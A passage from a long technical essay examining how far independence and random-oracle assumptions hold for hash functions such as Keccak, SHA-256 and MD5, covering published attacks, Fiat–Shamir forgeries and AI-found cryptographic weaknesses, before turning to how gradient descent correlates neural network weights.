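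An attacker faces one key, though, and real ciphers compute all their round keys from a single short one. Lai, Massey and Murphy therefore added the hypothesis of stochastic equivalence. For almost every fixed choice k₁, …, kᵣ of the round keys, it says that

P(ΔYᵣ = β | ΔX = α, keys k₁, …, kᵣ) ≈ P(ΔYᵣ = β | ΔX = α),

where ΔYᵣ is the difference after r rounds and the right-hand side averages over all keys. This is an assumption about a typical key, and cryptanalysts have found trails for which it fails.

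A hash function such as Keccak relies on the assumption even more heavily, since it has no key to average over. Its round constants are public and fixed, so the product of probabilities is accurate for Keccak only if those constants behave like typical random keys. Bertoni and colleagues consider the product a good approximation for trails with probability well above 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. The approximation fails near that value because the number of inputs that follow a trail must be a whole number. For less likely trails, the constants can determine whether any input follows the trail.

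Keccak's design still relies on the default assumption of independence, but the designers have reasons for making it. They know which operations could create dependence and have arranged the steps to scatter it.

### Why there are 24 rounds

Estimates of trail probabilities cover only attacks that follow trails. Keccak-f[1600] originally had 18 rounds, and its designers added more because of a different kind of attack. In 2009, Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Willi Meier exploited the fact that every output bit is a polynomial in the input bits, with XOR as addition and AND as multiplication. Since χ multiplies only two bits at a time, each round at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so the degree after nine rounds is at most 512.

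XORing a polynomial of degree 512 over all values of any 513 of its variables gives zero, much as the third differences of a quadratic sequence are zero. An attacker could therefore fix 1,087 input bits, run nine rounds on all 2⁵¹³ settings of the others, and know in advance that the outputs XOR to zero. Aumasson and Meier found such zero-sum sets for 16 rounds by starting from the middle of the computation and working in both directions. In response, the designers raised the number of rounds to 24. Christina Boura and Anne Canteaut extended the method to 18 rounds and then 20, and with Christophe De Cannière they reached all 24.

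The designers kept the number of rounds at 24 that time. They reckoned that a structural property of the permutation could threaten the hash function only if it showed up within 2⁸⁰⁰ evaluations. Exploiting this property over the full permutation takes about 2¹⁵⁷⁵ evaluations, and an incomplete set gives no information. They acknowledged that accepting the property strictly contradicts their original strategy of using a permutation with no structural properties except a short description.

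Keccak Team also estimated that 21 rounds would be enough to hide any structure in the permutation that 2⁸⁰⁰ evaluations could reveal, 13 to hide structure in the hash function built from it, and 11 to prevent an attacker from producing collisions inside the state. It expects its security claim to hold even with half the rounds. These judgements are based on known attacks, so the extra rounds are there to protect against attacks that nobody has found yet.

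### From a permutation to a hash function

The Keccak-f permutation takes inputs of one fixed length, and anyone can run it backwards, so SHA-3 uses the sponge construction to turn it into a hash function. For SHA3-256, the version with 256-bit digests, the program treats 1,088 bits of the state as exposed and 512 as hidden, and starts with all of them at zero. It pads the message, cuts it into 1,088-bit blocks, XORs each block into the exposed part, and runs the permutation after each one. The digest is the first 256 exposed bits at the end. The program never XORs message blocks into the hidden bits or includes those bits in the digest.

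A construction can introduce usable structure even when its inner function is ideal. The construction that SHA-256 uses, for instance, lets anyone who knows the digest and length of a secret message compute the digests of some longer messages that begin with it. Cryptographers therefore try to prove that a construction behaves like a random oracle when its inner function is ideal.

The inner function is public, so an attacker can query it as well as the hash function, and a proof that the digests look random is not enough. She can compute a digest from the inner function and compare it with the one she received. In 2004, Ueli Maurer, Renato Renner and Clemens Holenstein introduced a stricter notion called indifferentiability, which compares two worlds. In the real world, the attacker can query a truly random permutation and the hash function built from it. In the ideal world, she can query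 a random oracle and a simulator, an efficient program that answers queries to the permutation and can itself query the oracle to keep its answers consistent with it. The construction is indifferentiable from a random oracle if there is a simulator for which every attacker has only a negligible advantage over guessing when telling the two worlds apart.

A scheme that is secure with a random oracle then stays secure with the construction. If an attack worked in the real world, someone could run it with the simulator to break the scheme in the ideal world. *Impossibility Results for Indifferentiability with Resets* (Luykx, Andreeva and colleagues, 2012) points out that this guarantee is narrower than cryptographers first thought. It can fail for security goals that involve attacks in several separate stages, which matters for some uses of passwords.

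In *On the Indifferentiability of the Sponge Construction* (2008), Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues proved that the sponge meets the definition. Their simulator records every state that the attacker asks about. If the attacker could have reached a state by hashing some message, the simulator works out which message, gets the exposed part of its answer from the oracle, and picks the hidden part at random from values that have not come up before. Its answers then always agree with the oracle's. The attacker can still detect the simulator because these hidden parts never repeat, while a real random permutation would occasionally repeat one.

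With c hidden bits and N calls to the permutation, the attacker's advantage in telling the worlds apart is at most about

N(N + 1)/2ᶜ⁺¹.

For SHA3-256, c is 512, so after 2¹²⁸ calls the advantage is at most about 2⁻²⁵⁷. The bound becomes uninformative only as N approaches 2²⁵⁶. *The Sponge is Quantum Indifferentiable* (Alagic, Carolan and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to attackers with quantum computers.

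This proof does not rely on a default assumption of independence, because it starts from a truly random permutation. Keccak-f is not random, and Bertoni and colleagues state that no such bound is available for a concrete permutation. The theorem still rules out any successful attack that would work equally well on every permutation, so an attack on SHA-3 that beats the bound has to exploit a property specific to Keccak-f.

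### Destroyed structure and hidden structure

Keccak-f has plenty of structure. Its definition fits on a page, whereas a random permutation would be far too large to write down. It is also reversible, so it never erases a pattern in its inputs. For example, if Keccak-f is applied to every state whose first bit is 0, the results look patternless, but anyone can recognise one of them by running the permutation backwards and checking that the first bit is 0. A SHA3-256 digest contains only 256 of the final 1,600 bits, so someone who sees only the digest can't run the permutation backwards, and nobody knows a feasible way to find the pattern without the other 1,344 bits.

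Because Keccak-f is one to one, some state must map to the all-zero state, and running the permutation backwards from zero finds it immediately. Under the independence default, the chance that such a state exists would be only 63%, as it was for SHA-256.

Another regularity remains after all 24 rounds but is almost impossible to use. Any permutation can be built by swapping outputs two at a time, and it is even or odd depending on the number of swaps. Half of all permutations are odd, but Bertoni and colleagues show that Keccak-f is always even. Someone who had seen every output except the last two could use this to match those two to their inputs. Someone who had seen fewer outputs would learn nothing from it, and the designers do not think anyone can exploit it.

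A computer can check the whole table of about 34 million entries for a miniature version of the permutation with 25-bit states. Bertoni and colleagues counted its cycles, the loops that states follow when the permutation runs repeatedly. Versions with 1 to 12 rounds had 16.3 cycles on average, close to the 17.3 expected of a random permutation. But every version had an even number of cycles, as an even permutation on a table of this size must. Treating the permutation as random would therefore give about the right number of cycles but a 50% chance that the number is odd, when the true chance is zero.

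Keccak's designers allow for structure of this kind in their security claim. They claim that an attack using N calls to the permutation exceeds its success probability against a random oracle by at most 1 − exp(−N(N + 1)/2ᶜ⁺¹), which is nearly the bound in the sponge proof. But they exclude weaknesses that arise merely because Keccak-f has a compact description and runs efficiently, an exception that any usable hash function needs.

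## Where randomness assumptions about hash functions have failed

Attackers broke MD5 and SHA-1, even though their designers, like those of SHA-256 and Keccak later, wanted to leave no usable structure. These breaks are the most obvious evidence against the second premise, that design and years of public attack make relevant correlations in a hash function unlikely. Other failures had different causes, and some would affect any hash function, however well designed.

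### Length extension

MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all use the Merkle–Damgård construction, which Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård analysed independently in 1989. Each function keeps an internal state (256 bits long in SHA-256) that starts at a fixed public value. It pads the message, cuts it into 64-byte blocks, and feeds them one at a time to a compression function F, which takes the current state and a block and returns the next state. The final state is the digest, so anyone who has the digest can continue the computation from where it stopped.

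Suppose a payment service shares a 16-byte secret with a customer. The service accepts a request if it comes with the SHA-256 digest of the secret concatenated with the request. The customer sends "pay=10&to=bob" with the digest d, and an attacker, Eve, sees both.

1. The secret and the request are 29 bytes long together. SHA-256 pads them to 64 bytes with a marker byte, 26 zero bytes and an 8-byte field that records the length, 232 bits. So d is the state after one block.
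2. Eve writes a second block that starts with "&to=eve" and pads it as the end of a 71-byte string, with a recorded length of 568 bits.
3. She computes F(d, second block). This is the correct digest of the secret, the original request, the first block's padding and "&to=eve", in that order.
4. She sends the longer request with this digest. If the service uses the last recipient named in a request, it pays Eve.

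With a random oracle, the digest of the longer string would be independent of d, and Eve would guess it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. With SHA-256 she gets it right every time, although nothing is wrong with F. Gene Tsudik described the problem in 1992, and Bellare and Rogaway warned a year later that it made plain MD5 a poor substitute for a random oracle. Developers still made the mistake, and in 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used length extension to forge requests to the photo site Flickr.

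HMAC fully prevents length-extension attacks with little extra computation. It hashes the secret with the message, then hashes the result again with the secret, so the attacker never sees a state she can continue from. SHA-3 also prevents these attacks, because it keeps part of its internal state hidden.

### Collisions in MD5 and SHA-1

Anyone can find a collision in a hash function with a 128-bit digest, such as MD5, by computing about 2⁶⁴ digests, because that many digests form about 2¹²⁷ pairs and each pair matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang, Dengguo Feng, Xuejia Lai and Hongbo Yu announced collisions in MD5, and the method Wang and Yu published the next year needed only about 2³⁹ MD5 computations.

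The attack follows a differential trail that starts with a small difference between two messages and ends, two blocks later, with no difference. For a pair of messages to follow the trail, hundreds of bits in the state must have particular values. If those bits were random and independent, the probability would be negligible. But the attacker chooses the messages, and each of MD5's first 16 steps uses a fresh word of the message block, so she can calculate the word that produces the state she needs. This satisfies most of the conditions, leaving only about 37 to chance in the first block. Multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions gives a reasonable estimate for random messages, but greatly underestimates the chance that messages built to follow the trail will do so.

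In 1996, Hans Dobbertin found collisions in MD5's compression function, using a starting state he chose. Many organisations kept using MD5 despite this warning. In 2008, a team that included Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens used collisions to forge a certificate that could have let them impersonate almost any secure website. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft signature that also relied on an MD5 collision.

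SHA-1 failed more slowly. It expands the 16 words of each message block into 80, one per step, using only XORs and rotations. An attacker can therefore calculate exactly how a difference in the message spreads through all 80 words. She can choose a difference that disturbs one step and cancels the disturbance over the next five with fairly high probability. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Yu used such patterns to reduce the work needed to find a collision from 2⁸⁰ SHA-1 computations to about 2⁶⁹. Nobody produced a collision until 2017, when Stevens and colleagues at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same digest, after about 2⁶³ computations.

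No patch restored either function's security, so users had to switch to other hash functions. In 2007, NIST opened the competition that led to SHA-3, partly because SHA-256 resembles SHA-1 and might have had similar weaknesses.

Some estimates that treat MD5 as a random function still hold despite its collisions. An attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ tries to find an input with a digest chosen in advance if the function were random. In 2009, Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki reduced this to about 2¹²³ for MD5, and cryptanalysts improved on it again in 2026, but the attack is still theoretical. It is also still safe to assume that digests are random when estimating how many of a million ordinary files have an MD5 digest that starts with ten zeros.

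### How far attacks on SHA-256 and SHA-3 reach

Cryptanalysts gauge the safety margin of an unbroken function by attacking versions with fewer steps or rounds. The table compares the published collision attacks for ordinary computers. SHAKE128 belongs to the SHA-3 family and has an adjustable digest length.

| Function | Full length | Practical attacks reach | Best attacks reach |
|---|---|---|---|
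| MD5 | 64 steps | 64 | 64 |
| SHA-1 | 80 steps | 80 | 80 |
| SHA-256 | 64 steps | 36 | 37 |
| SHA3-256 | 24 rounds | 5 | 5 |
| SHAKE128 | 24 rounds | 5 | 6 |

For 12 years, the best collision attack on SHA-256 covered 31 steps. Then, in 2026, one group reached 37 steps using automated solvers, another made collisions practical for 35 steps, and a third reduced the work for 36 steps to 2⁵⁸·¹ computations, which is feasible. The method did not extend to 38 or 39 steps. As with MD5, the attacker can control part of the trail by choosing message words, but the rest becomes too unlikely in versions with more steps.

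Attacks on SHA-3 exploit its large state. An attacker can choose messages for which χ, the only nonlinear step, behaves linearly in the first round or two, and then get through those rounds by solving linear equations. Each round handled this way leaves her much less freedom to choose the message, so the method covers only a few rounds. The six-round attack on SHAKE128 takes about 2¹²³·⁵ computations, only about 20 times fewer than a generic search. Complexity estimates for these attacks are also open to revision. *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) recalculated the complexity of an attack on another member of the family.

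### Trails with a real probability of zero

Multiplying a trail's round probabilities gives an average over all keys. Lai, Massey and Murphy had to assume that this average is about right for almost every individual key, but recent work shows that it is often badly wrong.

Suppose a trail requires a certain bit u to be 0 in one round and u ⊕ k to be 0 in the next, where k is a key bit. Each condition holds half the time, so multiplying their probabilities predicts that both hold with probability 1/4. If k is 0, the two conditions are the same, so both hold with probability 1/2. If k is 1, they contradict each other and the trail is impossible. The predicted 1/4 is correct only as an average over the two values of k.

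In *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model*, Beyne and Rijmen showed how to calculate the exact probability of a differential characteristic for a given key as a sum of terms. One term is the usual product of the probabilities of each round, and the others measure how the conditions in different rounds depend on one another. The key, or the round constants if there is no key, determines the signs of these other terms.

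Beyne and Rijmen applied the method to KNOT, a family of permutations that reached the second round of a NIST competition for lightweight cryptography. Other researchers had proposed a collision attack on a hash function built from ten rounds of KNOT's 256-bit permutation. The attack used five trails, each with an estimated probability of 2⁻⁵⁶, for a total of about 2⁻⁵³·⁷. Beyne and Rijmen found that all five have probability zero, as do the 45 less likely trails they checked next. The sum for each of the five trails contains 64 terms of size 2⁻⁵⁶, and KNOT's round constants make them cancel. With certain other constants, the terms would all have the same sign and add up to 2⁻⁵⁰. The five trails could then have a total probability of about 2⁻⁴⁷·⁷, 64 times the original estimate.

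*Mind Your Path* (Peyrin and Tan, 2022) reports the same problem beyond KNOT, in the lightweight ciphers SKINNY and GIFT. It checked 58 trails from eight published articles. Of these, 21 of the 43 SKINNY trails and one of the 15 GIFT trails were impossible, and only six of the 58 worked for at least half of all keys. One seven-round SKINNY trail had a stated probability of 2⁻⁵². It works for about one key in 64, and for those keys its probability is about 2⁻⁴⁶, so the published figure was correct only as an average over all keys. The impossible GIFT trail had a stated probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁹, but its conditions contradict each other for every key.

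Errors in the average itself have a simpler cause, which is multiplying the probabilities of steps that are not independent. The cipher SPEEDY applies its S-boxes twice in each round, without the random key in between that would justify the multiplication. *Improved differential cryptanalysis of SPEEDY* found that nearly all published attacks on SPEEDY relied on incorrect probabilities. One of them, a supposed break of a full version of the cipher, used a main trail with probability zero.

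Some errors are smaller. For one seven-round trail of the cipher Speck-64, an average of 512 out of 2³⁰ random pairs should follow the trail if independence holds. Beyne and Rijmen calculated that the number is about 640 if two particular key bits are equal and about 384 if they differ. This difference explains most of the variation in an earlier experiment with 10,000 keys.

Many of these mistakes are easier to correct than to notice, and they went undetected for years because running 2⁵⁶ trials to check an estimate is impractical. Peyrin and Tan wrote software that looks for contradictory conditions, and they recommend that anyone who publishes a new trail check it for dependence on the key.

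The errors show that a function designed to scatter dependence can still have dependent internal steps. They are not evidence that the ciphers are weak, because most of the errors made attacks look better than they were. The same dependence appears even in AES, where any two-round trail, and most four-round trails, have probability zero for almost all keys and a single larger probability for the rest. AES is still secure as far as anyone knows, because an attacker needs a trail through the whole cipher that is likely enough to use, and correcting the probability of a very unlikely trail rarely makes it usable. The danger is that a key or set of constants could make a trail much more likely than its average, which a bound on the average does not rule out.

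### Schemes that no hash function can make secure

A hash function could resist every attack described so far and still be unsafe as a replacement for a random oracle. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (2002), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved that some signature and encryption schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. They first presented the result in 1998.

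They begin with an easy case that works for any fixed hash function f. A party receives a message m, asks the oracle for its digest, and reveals a secret if the digest equals f(m). With a random oracle, the two match with negligible probability. But if f replaces the oracle, every message reveals the secret.

A designer could avoid this trap by using a different hash function, or by picking one at random from a large family after the scheme is fixed. Canetti and colleagues therefore built a scheme that works against any function. The idea, leaving out some technicalities, is to let the message describe the hash function:

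1. Start with a secure signature scheme, and change only the signing step.
2. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a program and runs that program with the message itself as input.
3. The signer also asks the oracle for the digest of the message.
4. If the two results match, the signer outputs the secret key. Otherwise it signs as usual.

With a random oracle and 256-bit digests, the program's output is independent of the oracle's answer, so they match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. With a real hash function, an attacker can submit the function's source code as the program. The program then computes the same digest as the signer, and the attacker gets the key. The signer must handle programs of any reasonable length and running time, so in the paper's construction the attacker also supplies a short proof of what the program outputs.

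The attack relies only on the hash function having a short program. Every practical hash function has one, so a better-designed hash function would not prevent the attack. Cryptographers had believed that an attack on a scheme with a random oracle proof would have to exploit a flaw in the particular hash function. Canetti and colleagues trace this belief to the idea that an attacker can do nothing useful with a function's code except run it on inputs of her choice.

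One could object that no sensible designer would make a signer run messages as programs and hand over its key. The paper calls its schemes unnatural and does not suggest that published schemes have the same problem. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed so much about what follows that they wrote separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle model a bad abstraction for analysing security, since the trick can turn practically any scheme into one that is just as secure with an oracle but has no secure implementation. Goldreich thought a proof in the model could serve as a sanity check that rules out some bad designs, but advised against publishing such proofs while people misunderstood them. Halevi regarded the model as a useful engineering tool and said he would much rather see standards built on schemes with such proofs than on schemes without them.

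Practitioners have followed Halevi. When schemes with random oracle proofs have failed in use, the cause was usually an obviously broken hash function such as MD4 or MD5, and switching to a better one usually fixed the problem.

### Forged Fiat–Shamir proofs

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov weakened the argument that such schemes are contrived by attacking a kind of proof system that people actually use. These systems let someone prove the result of a long computation so that others don't have to repeat it. In the original, interactive form, the prover commits to some data, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover answers it. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced a way to do this without a live verifier, using a hash of everything sent so far as the challenge. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, the prover can't predict the challenge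 before committing.

A simplified version of the attack needs only a program that outputs two numbers, y₀ and y₁. The prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier saves time by checking a single combination of them,

(1 − r)y₀ + r·y₁ = 0,

for a random challenge r from a very large set. If the outputs are fixed in advance and not both 0, at most one value of r passes this test, so the lie almost always fails. But when r comes from a hash function, the program can contain a copy of that function and compute r for itself. It then outputs y₀ = r and y₁ = r − 1. Since (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0, the check passes although the outputs are never both 0.

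This would be impossible against a random oracle, because no program can contain one. The real attack works with any hash function, on systems based on a protocol that Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum devised. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any program, without changing what it computes, so that the system accepts a proof of a false result.

In *How to prove more false statements*, Fenzi (2026) extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. The attack applies when the attacker controls the program and can prepare a convincing proof before the system has fixed exactly what she is proving. In Fenzi's repair, the system converts the program into the equations that the proof is about, then derives the first challenge from those equations instead of from the program. He proves that the repaired system is as secure as the underlying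 protocol is when the equations don't come from a program.

Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, is not worried about practical attacks. He describes the new situations as slightly less weird than the old ones but still highly contrived. Fenzi calls the systems that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked natural and practically deployed. Both descriptions are fair, because the attack uses a contrived program in an ordinary proof system. A company that proves statements only about its own code faces little risk, but a service that accepts programs from strangers has to assume that some will be contrived.

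### Hash functions with simple algebra

Proof systems like these handle arithmetic on large numbers much more efficiently than the bit operations in SHA-256, so designers have built hash functions from arithmetic. One of the most widely used is Poseidon, which Khovratovich helped to design. Its nonlinear step raises a number to a small power, such as the fifth, modulo a large prime. Computing Poseidon inside a proof therefore takes little computation, which also makes it easy to include in a malicious program of the kind just described.

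It also gives attackers a simple way to describe the function. After ten rounds, each output is a polynomial in the inputs of degree at most 5¹⁰, or about ten million. An attacker who wants a particular output to be 0 can fix all the inputs except one and find a root of the resulting one-variable polynomial, which a computer can do at that degree. If the function were random and the prime were about 2⁶⁴, the attacker would need about 2⁶⁴ tries. The designers rely on using enough rounds to make such algebraic attacks impractical. Thirty rounds raise the degree to about 2⁷⁰, which is too high for this method.

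Better algebraic methods can weaken this defence. Attackers can often choose inputs that pass through the first rounds without raising the degree, so those rounds add little protection. In 2024, Augustin Bariant and colleagues found shortcuts that cast doubt on the security of the full versions of three similar functions, Anemoi, Arion and Griffin. The following year, cryptanalysts used faster root-finding methods to attack versions of Poseidon with fewer rounds. There is less reason to treat the outputs of these functions as random than those of SHA-256, because their designers deliberately kept structure that the designers of SHA-256 tried to remove, and attackers have had much less time to study it.

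### What failed attacks are worth now

A failed search for weaknesses is stronger evidence of their absence if the search was likely to find them. Suppose that a function has a 10% chance of containing a weakness, and that decades of public attack had an 80% chance of finding it if it existed. If nobody has found it, the chance that it exists falls to about 2%. If the attacks had only a 30% chance of finding it, that figure is about 7%. When better methods of attack appear, we learn that earlier searches were weaker than they could have been, so confidence based on them should drop.

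AI has started to supply better methods of attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks that researchers found in July with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other speeds up an attack on a seven-round version of AES; standard AES uses at least ten rounds. Neither affected systems in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model completed the HAWK work in about 60 hours.

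Checking such results can be harder than producing them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers keys. A modest speedup is harder to confirm when the attack is still far too slow to run. A machine-checked proof helps only if experts confirm that it states the right theorem. Errors in such estimates can last a long time, as the impossible trails in SKINNY and GIFT show.

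In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm in the statement, and they are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

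This should not count as a failure of a hash function. The companies recommend moving faster to NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace older methods for exchanging keys and signing documents. They say the weaknesses do not affect those standards, one of which is a signature scheme whose security depends entirely on hash functions from the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families. If the companies are right, their discoveries probably don't weaken those functions, at least for that use. But this is an inference from a short statement, and outsiders can't check it.

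The statement also says that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The public can share that trust only if it knows which systems the new models attacked and how much effort went into the attacks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that AI will eventually give us real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive. A few months of well-documented failed attacks by strong models could be better evidence of security than decades of human effort, but the companies have not published such a record for SHA-256 or SHA-3.

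The second premise therefore holds for standard hash functions in ordinary use, but the evidence comes more from public attempts to break them than from their design. Long use alone is not enough, since MD5 had been in use for about 12 years when Wang's team broke it. There were earlier signs of weakness, however. Dobbertin attacked MD5's compression function eight years before the first full collisions, and a theoretical attack on SHA-1 came 12 years before a real one. The best published collision attacks still fall 27 steps short of the full SHA-256 and 19 rounds short of the full SHA3-256. Those margins are good evidence that the functions have no collision weakness that current public methods can exploit. They are weaker evidence about what a much stronger attacker could do. Attacks on SHA-256 went from 31 to 37 steps after 12 years without progress, so a long pause does not mean attacks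 have reached their limit.

The premise is also reliable only for some questions. It has held up very well for questions like whether the digests of unrelated files will look independent, even with MD5. But it does not justify multiplying probabilities along a single trail without checking for contradictions, and it gives no protection when an attacker can put the hash function's code into the program whose output she is proving.

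## How gradient descent makes the parts of a network depend on one another

A short public rule generates Keccak's round constants without regard to what the rest of the function computes. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes each weight according to the current values of all the others. The third premise is that this process creates correlations and that nothing in a trained network makes the relevant ones unlikely. The formula for the gradient is enough to show that training creates correlations. It is harder to judge whether anything makes the relevant ones unlikely, because much of the randomness from initialization survives training.

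### What one update contains

Suppose a layer with weight matrix W receives a list of numbers h from the layer before it. It computes z = Wh and applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the loss L changes when zᵢ moves. Moving the weight Wᵢⱼ slightly moves zᵢ by hⱼ times as much, so ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢhⱼ. For the whole matrix,

∂L/∂W = δhᵀ.

This is an outer product, a table in which each entry is the product of one number from δ and one from h. Gradient descent averages these tables over a batch of training examples and subtracts η times the average from W.

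The numbers in h depend on the weights of every earlier layer. The error signal δ depends on the later layers, because the software calculates it by working backwards from the loss. If the next layer has weights V and error signal ε, then

δ = φ′(z) ⊙ Vᵀε,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. W and V are independent at initialization, but after one step W includes a term built from V. The update to V in turn uses φ(z), which depends on W.

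The pattern is easiest to see in a linear network, which has no φ, so that n layers simply multiply together. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, use the formula

∂L/∂Wₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀ ⋯ Wₙᵀ g W₁ᵀ ⋯ Wₖ₋₁ᵀ,

where g lists how the loss changes with each coefficient of the overall function. Every other layer's weight matrix appears in the update to layer k.

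### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers. The network computes w₂w₁x, and its training data come from the function 2x. If the squares of the inputs average 1, half the mean squared error is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². The algebra is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small:

dw₁/dt = (2 − w₁w₂)w₂ and dw₂/dt = (2 − w₁w₂)w₁.

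Multiplying the first equation by w₁ and the second by w₂ makes their right-hand sides equal, so w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate and w₁² − w₂² stays constant. Adding the equations shows that the sum w₁ + w₂ grows at a rate proportional to its size as long as the product is below 2. Subtracting them shows that, under the same condition, the difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks at a rate proportional to its size.

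Suppose the weights start at 0.1 and −0.03. Their sum is positive, so it grows while their difference shrinks. Training stops when the product reaches 2. Since w₁² − w₂² is still 0.0091, the weights end near 1.416 and 1.413. If the sum had started negative, both would have ended near −1.41.

When training is repeated many times from small, independent random weights, about half the runs end with both weights near 1.41 and half with both near −1.41. Each weight averages 0 across the runs, so the independence default gives an average product of 0, which would mean a network that ignores its input. That estimate is correct before training, but after training the product is 2 in every run.

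The default assumption of independence still works for some questions about the trained weights. The squares w₁² and w₂² each average about 2, and their product averages about 4, as independence predicts, because the weights depend on each other only through their signs.

It is easy to multiply any two weights in a trained network, but a layer with thousands of units has far more combinations of weights than an estimator can track. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the combinations left out. In a random network, we can assume that they mostly cancel because the weights are independent.

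### Balanced and aligned layers

The conservation law holds in much larger networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) covers networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. For each hidden unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. This is because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output the same, so the loss is flat in that direction and gradient flow doesn't move along it.

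That law concerns only the sizes of the weights. A stronger one applies to two neighbouring layers with no nonlinear function between them: the matrix

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

stays constant. Arora and colleagues had proved this for entirely linear networks, and Du and colleagues showed that only the two layers in question need to be linear.

A matrix can be thought of as a set of separate channels. Each channel responds to one input direction, stretches it by a factor called a singular value, and sends it out in another direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. If the weights start small and grow, the constant becomes negligible and W₁W₁ᵀ is almost equal to W₂ᵀW₂. The first layer's output directions must then match the second layer's input directions, with the same singular values.

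Ji and Telgarsky proved an extreme version of this dependence for linear networks that learn to separate two classes of data. As the loss falls to zero, the weights grow without limit, and each layer comes to act mainly on one input direction, which it maps to one output direction. The squared cosine of the angle between one layer's main output direction and the next layer's main input direction is at least 1 − C/s², where s is the later layer's largest singular value and C depends only on the initial weights. When s² reaches 100C, the squared cosine is at least 0.99, compared with an average of 0.001 for two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

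Correlations that are harmless under random weights can become harmful when the next layer's weights align with them. Suppose 1,000 units each sum 1,000 independent inputs of variance 1, using random weights of variance 1/1,000. Each unit has a variance of about 1, and the covariance between two units is typically about 0.03 in magnitude. A unit in the next layer combines these 1,000 units using weights whose squares sum to 1. If we treat the 1,000 units as independent, its variance should be about 1. With random weights in the next layer, that estimate is typically off by 4% or 5%. But if those weights point along the first layer's strongest output direction, the variance is about 4, because they add up the same covariances with matching signs.

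The proofs assume small or special starting weights, which practical networks don't have. Some later results close part of this gap. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) relies on a proof that any initial imbalance between linear layers dies away exponentially under weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) extends the study of conserved quantities to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

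Measurements of larger networks fit the theory less closely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers start out unbalanced, align slightly in their strongest directions soon after training begins, and then become more diffusely aligned, with no clear trend across models. One regular pattern appears in transformers, where each attention head's query and key matrices align. Attention heads move information between words, and these two matrices determine which earlier words each head draws on. The network multiplies them with no nonlinear function in between, which is the case where the stronger conservation law applies.

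### What one step does to random weights

For nonlinear networks, the most exact results concern the start of training. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the first gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network with random weights, in the limit where the numbers of training examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow large together.

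They proved that this step is almost exactly the outer product of two lists. One list measures how strongly each input correlates with the training labels, and the other contains the second layer's weights. Every hidden unit's weights therefore shift along the same direction in the data, by an amount proportional to that unit's second-layer weight. Likewise, in the two-weight network, w₁ moves in proportion to w₂.

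In a layer with as many units as inputs, scaled in the usual way, the singular values of the random weights lie between 0 and 2. If a gradient descent step adds an outer product of size θ greater than 1, one singular value moves out to θ + 1/θ, which is 2.5 when θ = 2, and the rest barely change. Researchers call the outlying value a spike and the random-looking remainder the bulk. If θ is less than 1, no spike appears, even though the step has shifted the weights in the same coordinated way. Singular values that look random are therefore only weak evidence that the weights are independent.

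Ba and colleagues also found that a form of the independence default can still hold after some training. After a fixed number of small steps, the network's error is the same as if each hidden unit computed a linear function of the input plus independent random noise. While this holds, the network can't predict better than the best linear formula. It can learn something nonlinear only when the approximation fails, and for some functions one sufficiently large step is enough to make it fail.

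Two papers complicate the picture of trained weights as a random matrix plus a signal. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), the spikes depend on the initial random weights because the signals that produce them have already passed through those weights, so an analyst can't treat the spikes and the random part as independent. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) describes spikes that carry no information about the function the network is learning, so structure in the weights does not always reflect something useful the network has learned. These spikes arise when training uses a stream of random examples, through the interaction between the updates, the second layer and what the network has already learned.

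### What a full training run does

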